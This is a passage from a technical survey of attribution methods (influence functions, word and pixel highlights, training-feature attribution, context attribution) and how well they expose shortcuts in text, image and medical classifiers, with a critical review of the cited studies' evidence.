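This makes the interaction explanation plausible for the shared-word test, but it has two weaknesses. If single-word scores were merely uninformative about inference, they would be unrelated to influence, but Han and colleagues found a reversed relation. Interactions also matter in sentiment analysis, where the methods agreed. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives BERT examples in which "not" and "bad" together push a review towards a positive label although most of the words have negative scores. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues hid random sets of words in long film reviews and tried to predict a sentiment classifier's output from the words that remained. As the number of trials grew, predictions that added up single-word scores stopped improving, while predictions that included interactions kept getting better. The explanation therefore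 holds only if interactions matter more in inference or are of a different kind, which the consistency tests did not measure.

Small samples could also explain part of the result. Han and colleagues give no error ranges for the overlap rates, and the crucial gap in inference, between 46.0% and 33.0%, is based on averages over only 30 items. If four items went from keeping their whole list to losing all of it, the gap would be 13 points. The gap between the median word and the other two is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

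Influence estimates can also change when a model is retrained. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, retrained small image classifiers from new random initialisations and found that the top tenth of the influence ranking overlapped by only about 26%, compared with 10% by chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports similar inconsistency when the training data are reshuffled. Text models may be steadier. In *Make Every Example Count* (2023), the influence of training examples on their own loss had a rank correlation of 0.78 between two runs of one model. Instability between runs limits how far the inference result generalises, but it cannot easily explain why deleting different words from the same input to the same model had such different effects. Random error in the estimates should affect every deletion, yet deleting the median word left 79% of the list unchanged.

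The gradient score may be a bigger problem, because it is only a local estimate and deleting a word can have a different effect, especially if the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Even an accurate word score would not support the expectation behind the deletion test. For a classifier with two labels, the loss gradient used in the influence function is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta s$$

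where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label and $s$ is its log-odds. If deleting a word changes only $p$, every influence score grows or shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if $\nabla_\theta s$ changes direction or the prediction flips. A flip would reverse the sign of every score if the influence were recomputed for the new label, and could replace the whole list. A word can therefore have a large effect on confidence and little effect on the ranking, without either attribution being wrong.

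The comparison also changes both the task and the distance from the training data, because the sentiment items resemble their training data while the inference items come from HANS, a dataset built to expose reliance on word overlap. Repeating the tests on ordinary inference items would separate the two effects. HANS could also test the interaction explanation more precisely. Deleting "secretary" from the first sentence leaves an unmatched word in the second, while deleting it from the second leaves all of that sentence's remaining words matched. If overlap drives the influence ranking, deletions from the first sentence should change the ranking more.

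### Did the answer come from the prompt or the training data?

Large language models raise a similar problem, because they can often find an answer in a document in the prompt or recall it from training. Context attribution applies feature attribution to passages in the prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a passage's influence as the effect of removing it, as in occlusion.

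Under this definition, a passage may get no credit for information that the model already has. Suppose the correct answer has a log-probability of −0.1 if the fact is in the prompt, the training data or both, and −6 if it is in neither. When the fact is in both, neither removing the passage nor retraining without the fact changes the log-probability on its own. Context attribution and data attribution therefore both give zero, although the answer depends on having at least one source. The interaction formula, applied to the passage and the training text instead of two words, gives $-0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 - 6 = -5.9$. The negative value shows that the sources are redundant, but computing it requires the log-probability for all four combinations, with and without each source.

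Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran part of this experiment. They fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity text and applied four context attribution methods before and after. The passage rankings from before and after fine-tuning had an agreement score of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical and the top places count most. With the three methods that measure changes in the answer's likelihood, attribution scores tended to fall after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues call the attributions unfaithful because a passage still supports the answer when the model also knows its content. But if removing the passage no longer affects the answer, a low score is correct under the removal definition, though it doesn't prove that the passage is irrelevant. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much of the change in rankings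 is due to the new knowledge rather than to fine-tuning in general.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to distinguish passages in the fine-tuning corpus from new ones, but all four methods performed at about chance. This fits the invented example, since a redundant passage and an irrelevant one can both score near zero.

A model's internal activations carry more information than text alone about whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built prompts that left only one of these sources available. They either removed a name the model could recall, so it had to use memory, or kept a name it could not recall, so it had to use the prompt. A linear probe then identified the source with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of up to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only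 the text reached about 0.66, so wording explains some of the probe's success but not most of it. When both sources were sufficient, the probe assigned 87.1% of answers to the prompt. Brink and colleagues infer that models prefer the prompt, but they had no independent label for the source in these cases, and they had trained the probe only on cases with one available source. The probe may partly detect that the answer is visible in the prompt. When they placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, accuracy fell to 72%.

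In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a document in the prompt, and used the difference to help identify documents from the model's pretraining data. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models (0.5 is chance). The pretraining documents were Wikipedia text from before March 2017 and the other documents dated from after February 2018, so the classifier may partly have detected newer material. Most of the signal remained in three models after controlling for topic, but it collapsed on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues stress that training on a document makes recall possible but doesn't show that a particular answer came from memory.

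Another option is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) used a form of activation patching to test what such a report depends on. Four models answered simple factual questions with a document in the prompt, then reported whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. After a model had answered, replacing its stored activations for the document never changed the report, but replacing those for the question and answer with activations from a run with the same words and a different document changed it every time. The report therefore depends on a trace left while the model was answering. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. Shifting the same activations during answering sometimes changed which source supplied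 the answer, which suggests some connection to actual use.

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared context and data attribution more directly in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, by scoring each example both as a prompt demonstration and as a training example. They ranked the examples by how often each one, when placed in the prompt, made the correct answers to test questions more likely. They then compared this ranking with a gradient-based influence ranking that omits the Hessian. When the training and test examples came from the same instruction-following dataset, the rank correlation was 0.73 for one model and 0.54 for another. For training examples from other tasks, it was between 0.07 and 0.21.

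To find the source of the disagreement, they also took one real training step on each example. The gradient ranking still matched the effect of that step on the other tasks, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.88, while the prompt ranking did not, so the gradient approximation was not the main cause. Reading an example in the prompt and training on it have similar effects when the example resembles the test question, but quite different ones otherwise.

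The result may also depend on the data attribution method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within each of these families but little between them. Agreement between families varied with the task but was stable across models. Han and colleagues compared only one gradient-based word score with one gradient-based influence score, so a different data attribution method might have reversed their result on either task.

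## Tracing a prediction to features inside training examples

An influence ranking lists whole documents or images, so the reader has to work out what made them influential. Han and colleagues could connect their inference examples to word overlap because they already suspected that artifact and measured it. Someone who didn't suspect it would have to spot the pattern by reading the examples.

Training-feature attribution is meant to find the pattern automatically. It computes a data attribution score for a training example, then uses that score as the target of a feature attribution. This highlights words or pixels in the training example instead of the test input. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name and compared several versions on text classifiers.

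### From influential examples to influential words

The gradient form is older than the name. Koh and Liang asked how the loss on a test example would respond to a small change in a training input $x$. Their answer is the influence function with a different last factor:

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The factor $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ measures how changing each part of $x$ would change the example's loss gradient with respect to the parameters, so the formula gives one number per pixel or embedding value. Koh and Liang used it to design training images that cause test errors, and noted that it can also identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues average the gradient over the values in each word's embedding to get one score per word.

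In the two-input model, the split of the label decomposition gave the second feature of example $b$ the largest credit, +3. The gradient form, with the output as the target, gives it 0, which matches the retraining test. It gives the first feature of $b$ −2, so raising that feature from 1 to 1.01 would lower the test prediction from 1 to 0.98. Yet $b$ as a whole has zero influence in this model, so changing a feature's value can affect the prediction even when changing the example's weight does not.

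Language models add a complication because each word of a training text is both a word to predict and context for later words. Grosse and colleagues score the prediction of each word separately. To measure a word's influence as context, they propose rescaling its embedding slightly and measuring how the influence changes, though they admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores words only as predictions. It compares the log-probability of each training word under two updated copies of the model and takes the absolute difference, so the score doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the output. In one example about facts, the highlighted words included "centered on the city of Rome", and in one about style, they marked first-person narration.

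Pezeshkpour and colleagues also developed two forms that pool many training examples. The aggregated-token form takes the most and least influential examples for a test prediction, finds the highest-scoring word in each, and counts which words appear most often. The discriminator form trains a simple classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential using only the words they contain, then lists the words with the largest weights. It needs no gradient with respect to the words, so it works with any data attribution method, but it ignores word order.

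### Artifacts in reviews, tweets and questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT classifiers and ranked training examples in two ways. The first was relative influence, which divides an example's influence by the size of the parameter change it causes, so that a few unusual examples don't dominate every list. The second was the Euclidean distance between a training example and the test example. They scored words with plain gradients or with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input.

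Some film reviews in the IMDB dataset contain a numerical rating, such as 8/10, that reveals the label. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of predictions, and replacing it with its opposite (a 9 with a 1, for example) changed 34%. The classifier therefore used ratings, although the remaining text was usually enough to produce the same prediction. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among each method's top five words.

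They ran a similar test for word overlap in natural language inference, using HANS items that the model wrongly judged to be entailments. Highlighting words in a HANS item cannot single out overlap, because every word in its second sentence also appears in the first. Training examples do contain unshared words, so a method that keeps choosing shared ones reveals the pattern. They measured how often the top-scoring word in a training example appeared in both of its sentences.

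| Method | Rating in the top five words | Top word shared by both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradients alone | 64% | n/a |
| Integrated gradients alone | 78% | n/a |
| Relative influence alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence + gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence + discriminator | 48% | n/a |
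| Distance + gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Distance + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Distance + discriminator | 99% | n/a |

Combining methods could hurt as well as help. Integrated gradients found the rating in 78% of cases on their own, but in only 53% when applied to training examples chosen by distance. Yet that combination was the best at finding word overlap, so a researcher who didn't know what kind of artifact to expect would have had no good way to choose a method.

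The score of 0% for relative influence alone understates how much information about ratings the influence ranking contains. To get a word list from influence alone, Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in an influential review equal importance, so common words probably filled the top five. The discriminator uses the same ranking and no word gradients, but it selects words that separate the most influential reviews from the least influential, and it found the rating in 48% of cases. The comparison with word highlights is also uneven, because the highlights came from a single review, while the aggregated lists drew on the top and bottom tenths of the training set, or 1,000 reviews.

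The overlap results need similar caution because training examples close to a HANS item may themselves have high overlap, in which case even a random word would often be shared. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give no figure for distance alone, so it is unclear how much of the 80.9% comes from the highlighting. They do give this baseline for relative influence, and there adding word scores raised the rate only from 32.0% to at most 39.5%.

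They also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, they noticed nothing unusual when they read the influential training tweets. Word highlights, pooled over misclassified tweets, pointed to "you", "the", "@" and several punctuation marks. Training-feature attribution pointed to "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Both lists leave out words from a hate speech lexicon. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions and masking "you" changed 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. However, the words that only training-feature attribution found were not consistently more important. Masking "trash" changed 5.0% of predictions, while masking "the", which only the word highlights found, changed 12.7%. "White" may not be a pure artifact, because "white trash" is an insult and masking "white" in it removes real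 evidence.

In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the influential training examples to find a pattern in the form of the questions. For a test question such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question also asked whether one thing was the same as another. For half of the test questions containing "same", the discriminator ranked that word among its top ten. Rewording the test questions as "Is X and Y the same?" changed 10% of the answers, when it should have changed none, and rewording them as "Is X different from Y?" changed only 23%, when it should have changed all of them. The second result shows that the model often ignored the meaning of the question, but it is weak evidence that the model relied on the exact wording, since most answers stayed the same when the wording changed.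 Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the question form does not correlate with a particular label, so it doesn't quite fit their definition of an artifact.

In these cases, word highlights revealed the ratings and the tweet words, influential examples revealed the word overlap and the question form, and training-feature attribution revealed all four. This split makes sense because a single word can stand out within one input, while a pattern such as overlap is easier to recognise across several examples.

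Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend confirming any suspected artifact by editing test inputs, as they did with the ratings and tweets. Such edits can show that the model relies on a feature, but not that it learned to do so from the highlighted training examples. To test that, a researcher would have to mask the feature in those examples and retrain the model.

### Can people find an artifact this way?

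In a small user study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive training reviews. The other versions used first names and pronouns. In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated the label. Each student did three tasks, one per attribution method, with a different type of artifact each time. They saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could try their own text on the model.

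| Explanation shown | Artifacts identified | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word highlights | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early. The advantage of training-feature attribution over word highlights is tentative, because each method had nine attempts and the results have no error ranges. Both methods beat influential examples alone by a much larger margin. The planted words also predicted the training labels almost perfectly, which made them easier to find than most natural artifacts would be.

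The method also needs test examples that expose the artifact, a requirement Pezeshkpour and colleagues call its biggest caveat. Every test review in the ratings experiment contained a rating, and every HANS item had word overlap. Simple statistics of the training data don't need such examples. One measure of how strongly each word is associated with a label ranked a number among the top five words for the whole IMDB training sample. But such statistics cannot show whether a model uses a word or find patterns that involve several words.

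### Regions of training images

Pixels carry little meaning individually, so the image version produces a heatmap instead of a list. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George score each training image by the cosine of the angle between two loss gradients:

$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)\big)$$

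A positive score means a small training step on $z$ should also reduce the loss on the test image. The heatmap is the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels, averaged over noisy copies to smooth it.

Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these tended to return atypical images with a high loss. The images selected by cosine looked more like the test image, and Bacha and George found them easier to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a questionable reason to prefer the cosine, since a training image can shape a prediction without resembling the test image. The cosine also leaves out the inverse Hessian, as did the simplified score that was inaccurate for same-label digits in Koh and Liang's experiment. However, the cosine had passed three basic tests of similarity-based explanations in earlier work, including one that checks whether the scores change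 when the model's parameters are randomised.

The heatmap depends on both the training image and the test image. If a training photograph contains a person and a dog, the heatmap highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when the test image shows a dog. A feature attribution computed from the training photograph alone does not change with the test image.

To check the maps quantitatively, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and drew candidates from the remaining 10%. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 highest-scoring candidates. In each candidate, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels and replaced the rest with the dataset average. They then took one training step on the masked image and measured the change in test loss. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping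 a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was clear when they kept up to 60% of pixels, but not at 70%.

Bacha and George call this masking and retraining, but the test takes only one extra training step, on images that the network had not trained on. It shows that the highlighted pixels would be useful for a further update, which is weaker than showing that such pixels produced the original prediction. The masking itself also seems to affect the result. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.156, while keeping the top 30%, which includes those same pixels, lowered it by only 0.042. The heavily altered images may cause unusual updates.

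In their clearest example, they planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep, but not to images of cows, and fine-tuned a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image, which didn't reveal the cause of the error. The most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps on those images highlighted the squares.

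Grad-CAM could not have highlighted the square, because the test image didn't contain one. Applying it to a training image might have exposed the shortcut too, but only if someone had thought to look there. Data attribution identifies which training images to inspect.

In a follow-up, Bacha and George trained networks on images of dogs, ships and cars, varying the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks increasingly classified ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the top-scoring pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the patch. The maps therefore tracked a known change in the networks' behaviour, although each setting used only five test images.

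Other work places heatmaps on both the training image and the test image. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose output is a weighted sum over training examples. Each term includes the product of the two images' activations, summed over hidden units. Layer-wise relevance propagation then passes each unit's share back through the network to the pixels of both images. When a classifier mistook a slanted 9 for a 3, the paired heatmaps matched parts of the 9 to the three horizontal strokes of 3s in the training set.

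In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) used a later version of this method alongside component attribution. They studied a model trained to recognise individual gorillas and fitted a probe that read a gorilla's sex from the model's activations. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction made 24% of test images match a gorilla of the opposite sex, compared with under 4% for random directions, so the model uses this direction. The heatmaps mostly covered faces and anatomy, but in pictures of a female nursing an infant they often covered the infant too.

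Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut. An infant is evidence that the adult holding it is female, but a probe that relies on infants might misjudge females without one. Covering the infants and running the probe again would test this. The maps explain the probe, which learned from sex labels that the recognition model never saw, so the infant may affect the probe's output without affecting recognition.

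As in the two-input model, their data attribution shows that something can contribute to a result without being necessary for it. Images of young adult males, which are hard to tell from females, were four times as common among the main contributors to the probe as in its training set. But removing any one gorilla and refitting the probe changed its AUC by at most 0.016, and removing some of the top contributors improved it.

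### Image patches and phrases in vision-language models

A training example's influence can also be divided among units inside the model. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, did this for language models with SAE latents. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extended the approach to models that take both images and text. They compute

$$A_{tj} = r_{tj} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{I}}{\partial r_{tj}}$$

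where $\mathcal{I}$ is the training example's influence on the test loss and $r_{tj}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at position $t$, which may be a word or an image patch. This is gradient times input, applied to the latents of a training example. Adding up the scores over all positions shows how much of the influence passes through a latent, and adding them up over a phrase or image region shows where in the example it arises. For one test image of a medicine bottle, the influence of the top training examples passed through latents related to medicine, bottles and the wooden surface underneath.

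Such maps are useful only if each latent responds to a small part of the image, so Yao and colleagues trained the SAE to favour connected regions and match them with the phrases describing them. In one visual question-answering model, the average share of patches on which a latent was active fell from 69% to 12%.

They then tested whether the latents affect the answers. In another model on the same task, removing the 256 latents with the highest influence scores changed 38.3% of answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active latents. Keeping only the top 64 latents by influence preserved 75.0% of answers, compared with 48.3% for the top 64 by activation. These results are evidence that the latents matter to the answers, but weaker evidence about the role of the training data. The influence score uses the gradient of the test loss and the activation ranking does not, which gives the influence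 score an advantage unrelated to training examples. A fairer comparison would be with attribution patching on the test input, which uses the gradient but no training data.

Yao and colleagues also removed the image from each test question and recomputed the scores. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.80 to −0.56 for training examples and from 0.54 to 0.80 for latents. They conclude that the image changes which training examples support a prediction more than it changes the concepts involved. Some of the latents' stability may come from the scoring method, because each latent's score includes its activation on the training example, which doesn't depend on the test image. The negative correlations are also surprising, because unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero. Removing the image partly reversed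 the order of the training examples.

The scores depend heavily on how the inverse Hessian is approximated. When Yao and colleagues estimated it with an iterative solver, the top-ten lists after 10 steps and after 160 steps had no training examples in common. Another approximation gave almost identical rankings when they recomputed it from different samples of the data, with a correlation of 0.993, but only because it barely corrected the gradients, so stable rankings are not evidence of accurate ones. The approximation they chose closely matched exact calculations on small test problems.

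Yao and colleagues leave validation against retraining to future work. It should be feasible, since the models have about two billion parameters and had already been adapted to each task with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Repeating that fine-tuning with the highlighted patches or phrases masked, and again with random ones masked, would show whether the maps identify what the models learned from.

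## Unknown shortcuts in medical image models

The students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' user study knew that someone had planted an artifact, but an engineer checking a diagnostic model before a hospital installs it usually doesn't know whether there is one to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts how a pneumonia classifier relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

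In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution would alert an engineer to an unknown shortcut. They applied feature attribution, data attribution and a score for concept directions to models with the same planted shortcuts. If all three methods miss a shortcut for the same reason, their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

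### Planting the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a signal to the training images of one class only. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty class. The datasets are semi-synthetic because they combine real images with an artificial signal.

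To check that a model relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that lacked it and that the model had placed in other classes. They then measured how often the prediction switched to the class the signal had been planted in. A model counted as a shortcut model if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time. The normal models used as controls had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

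They tested four heatmap methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass). For data attribution, they computed influence functions on a linear model that approximated the network.

The third method, TCAV, is a form of component attribution because it scores directions in the model's activations that represent concepts. The user supplies images that show a concept, a linear classifier finds the matching direction, and the score measures how sensitive the model's output for a class is to that direction. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the joints and bones that radiologists inspect, plus the planted signals.

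Four measures compare the resulting explanations:

| Measure | What it compares | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | Shortcut model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that marks only the signal | The method finds a signal that the user knows to include |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Shortcut and normal models, on images without the signal | A user who doesn't know the signal gets no warning |
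| False alarm (FAM) | Shortcut and normal models, on images with the signal | A normal model looks like a shortcut model |
| False alarm, ideal (FAM-GT) | Normal model's explanation of an image with the signal, and the ideal one | The method blames a signal that the model ignores |

Heatmap similarity here means the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation (GBP) has its own columns because its results differed.

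| Measure and signal | Hand, gradient methods | Hand, GBP | Knee, gradient methods | Knee, GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.76 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.31 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.66 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.67 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.69 |
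| False alarm, blur | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.58 |
| False alarm (ideal), tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.63 |

### Missing a shortcut that the model uses

When the user knew to look for the tag, the heatmaps found it fairly well. They mostly failed to find the blur even with that knowledge. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and their conclusions follow the lower figures.)

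They conclude that heatmaps give no warning to a user who doesn't know the signal. The cause-for-concern scores support this only for guided backpropagation. With the other methods, the heatmaps of shortcut and normal models were only weakly similar on the paper's own scale, so they did differ. But there is no baseline for that difference, and two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. Even a real difference would be hard to use, because the engineer has no normal version of the model to compare it with.

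TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the user tested for each as a concept. When the user tested only anatomical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal models for any of the signals.

Influence functions did better on the blur. For all three signals, when a test image contained the signal, the top-ranked training images contained it more often in shortcut models than in normal ones. But the user still had to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. Adebayo and colleagues evaluated this method by the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. This measure could mislead, because a high share normally suggests a sensible model, but the share rose in shortcut models, where every training image with the signal belonged to one class.

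### Flagging a shortcut that the model ignores

Heatmaps also highlighted the tag for normal models, so a user could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the model used it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal tag-only heatmap slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for models that used the tag (0.71).

Guided backpropagation had the best scores for finding a known tag and the worst for false alarms. In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced a trained network's upper layers with random weights, and the heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. This suggests that the method is insensitive to much of what the model has learned, so it highlights a conspicuous tag whether or not the model relies on it.

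Comparing similarity scores between normal and shortcut models, as in the dog example, is safer than relying on the absolute values. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) computed the known-signal measure for artificial heatmaps and got 0.965 for pure noise and 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues got almost zero when they compared random images, so the score seems to depend on how it is calculated.

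Some of these false alarms may also reflect a real but small effect, because a tag can change the output slightly without changing the predicted class. Gradients can detect that effect, but the test for normal models counts only changes of class.

Adebayo and colleagues report fewer false alarms for TCAV, but the evidence is confusing because their test found no significant difference between normal and shortcut models on images with the signal, which is a bad sign by their own definition.

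Component attribution may have produced a false alarm of its own in a more recent study. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 attention heads of an image model and found one that often attends to text in the corner of chest X-rays. In 62% of 200 images, the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the lungs. Filling in the corner with realistic texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by half in those images and left it unchanged in the rest. Yet when they ablated the head in a model fine-tuned for diagnosis, about as many predictions changed for the images where it favoured the corner (4.9%) as for the others (5.2%). Ablating two more heads as well changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

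Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model stores the annotation redundantly, so other components take over. The results fit equally well with a model that doesn't use the annotation for diagnosis. The head already behaved this way after pretraining on ordinary photographs, before it could have learned any link between annotations and disease. It also attended to a plain grey patch in the corner, which suggests it responds to contrast. Filling in the corner and checking whether the *diagnosis* changes would help distinguish the two explanations, because filling it in removes the annotation for every component at once.

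### What users decided

In the 2020 study, 54 people rated whether they would sell various dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One classifier had learned to recognise breeds from image backgrounds, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas. Heatmaps clearly highlighted the planted backgrounds in a related test on birds and dogs, but the flawed classifier still received a median rating of 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, and some participants recommended it. Participants rejected models with scrambled labels or random upper layers more firmly, mainly because those models made obvious mistakes. The background model made few mistakes because its test images had the same backgrounds as its training images.

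The 2022 study added a control group that saw only predictions, and told some of its 200 participants about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

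Among participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, which indicates some doubt but not rejection. Influential examples lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so they did not help people tell the two apart. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. The medians are coarse, however, and the informed control group preferred the shortcut model to the normal one. Participants also judged dog classifiers, so the study cannot show what a radiologist would notice in an X-ray.

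### Why agreement adds so little

The three types of attribution calculate different things, but all of them depend on what the user supplies. Heatmaps and influence rankings need a test image that contains the tag, and TCAV needs the user to define the tag as a concept. If the user doesn't suspect the tag and has no images with it, all three can miss it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of three methods finds a shortcut 60% of the time when the test images contain the signal, and never when they don't. Their errors are otherwise independent, and there are no false alarms. Suppose also that the auditor's images have a 10% chance of containing the signal. If the model uses the shortcut, the probability that all three methods find nothing is

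$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4^3 \approx 0.906$$

An auditor who initially saw a 50% chance that the model uses a shortcut would lower that estimate to 48.5% after one clean result and to 47.5% after three. If the images were certain to contain the signal, three clean results would lower it to 6%. Better test images would therefore help far more here than additional types of attribution.

Methods can also agree on a false alarm. A heatmap and an attention head may both highlight a tag because it has high contrast, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

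### Can better methods or better data find unknown shortcuts?

Cardozo and colleagues dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They trained many small models on images of simple shapes, half of them with a planted shortcut, and then trained a classifier to recognise shortcut models from their explanations. On one dataset, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time with heatmaps, even for images that lacked the signal and came from unaffected classes. With influential examples, it was right 62% to 84% of the time on the same kind of image, where chance was 50%. Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. But the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same shortcut, so the experiment didn't test whether it could detect an unknown one. A fairer test would use a type of shortcut absent from its training.

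Hybrid methods need less advance knowledge. Training-feature attribution, for instance, can suggest artifacts that nobody has named, though it needs test examples that expose them. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test images that the training data influence in similar ways, then look for groups with low accuracy. If only the last layer counts, two images tend to fall into the same group when this product is large:

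$$(y-p)^\top (y'-p') \; x^\top x'$$

Here $y$ is an image's true label, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ its activations in the last layer. Primes mark the same quantities for the other image. The method can find a shortcut the user hasn't named, but only if the model makes mistakes. When a shortcut leads the model to the right answer with high confidence, $y-p$ is close to zero and the image contributes almost nothing. If every test image comes from the hospital where the shortcut works, there may be no failing group to find.

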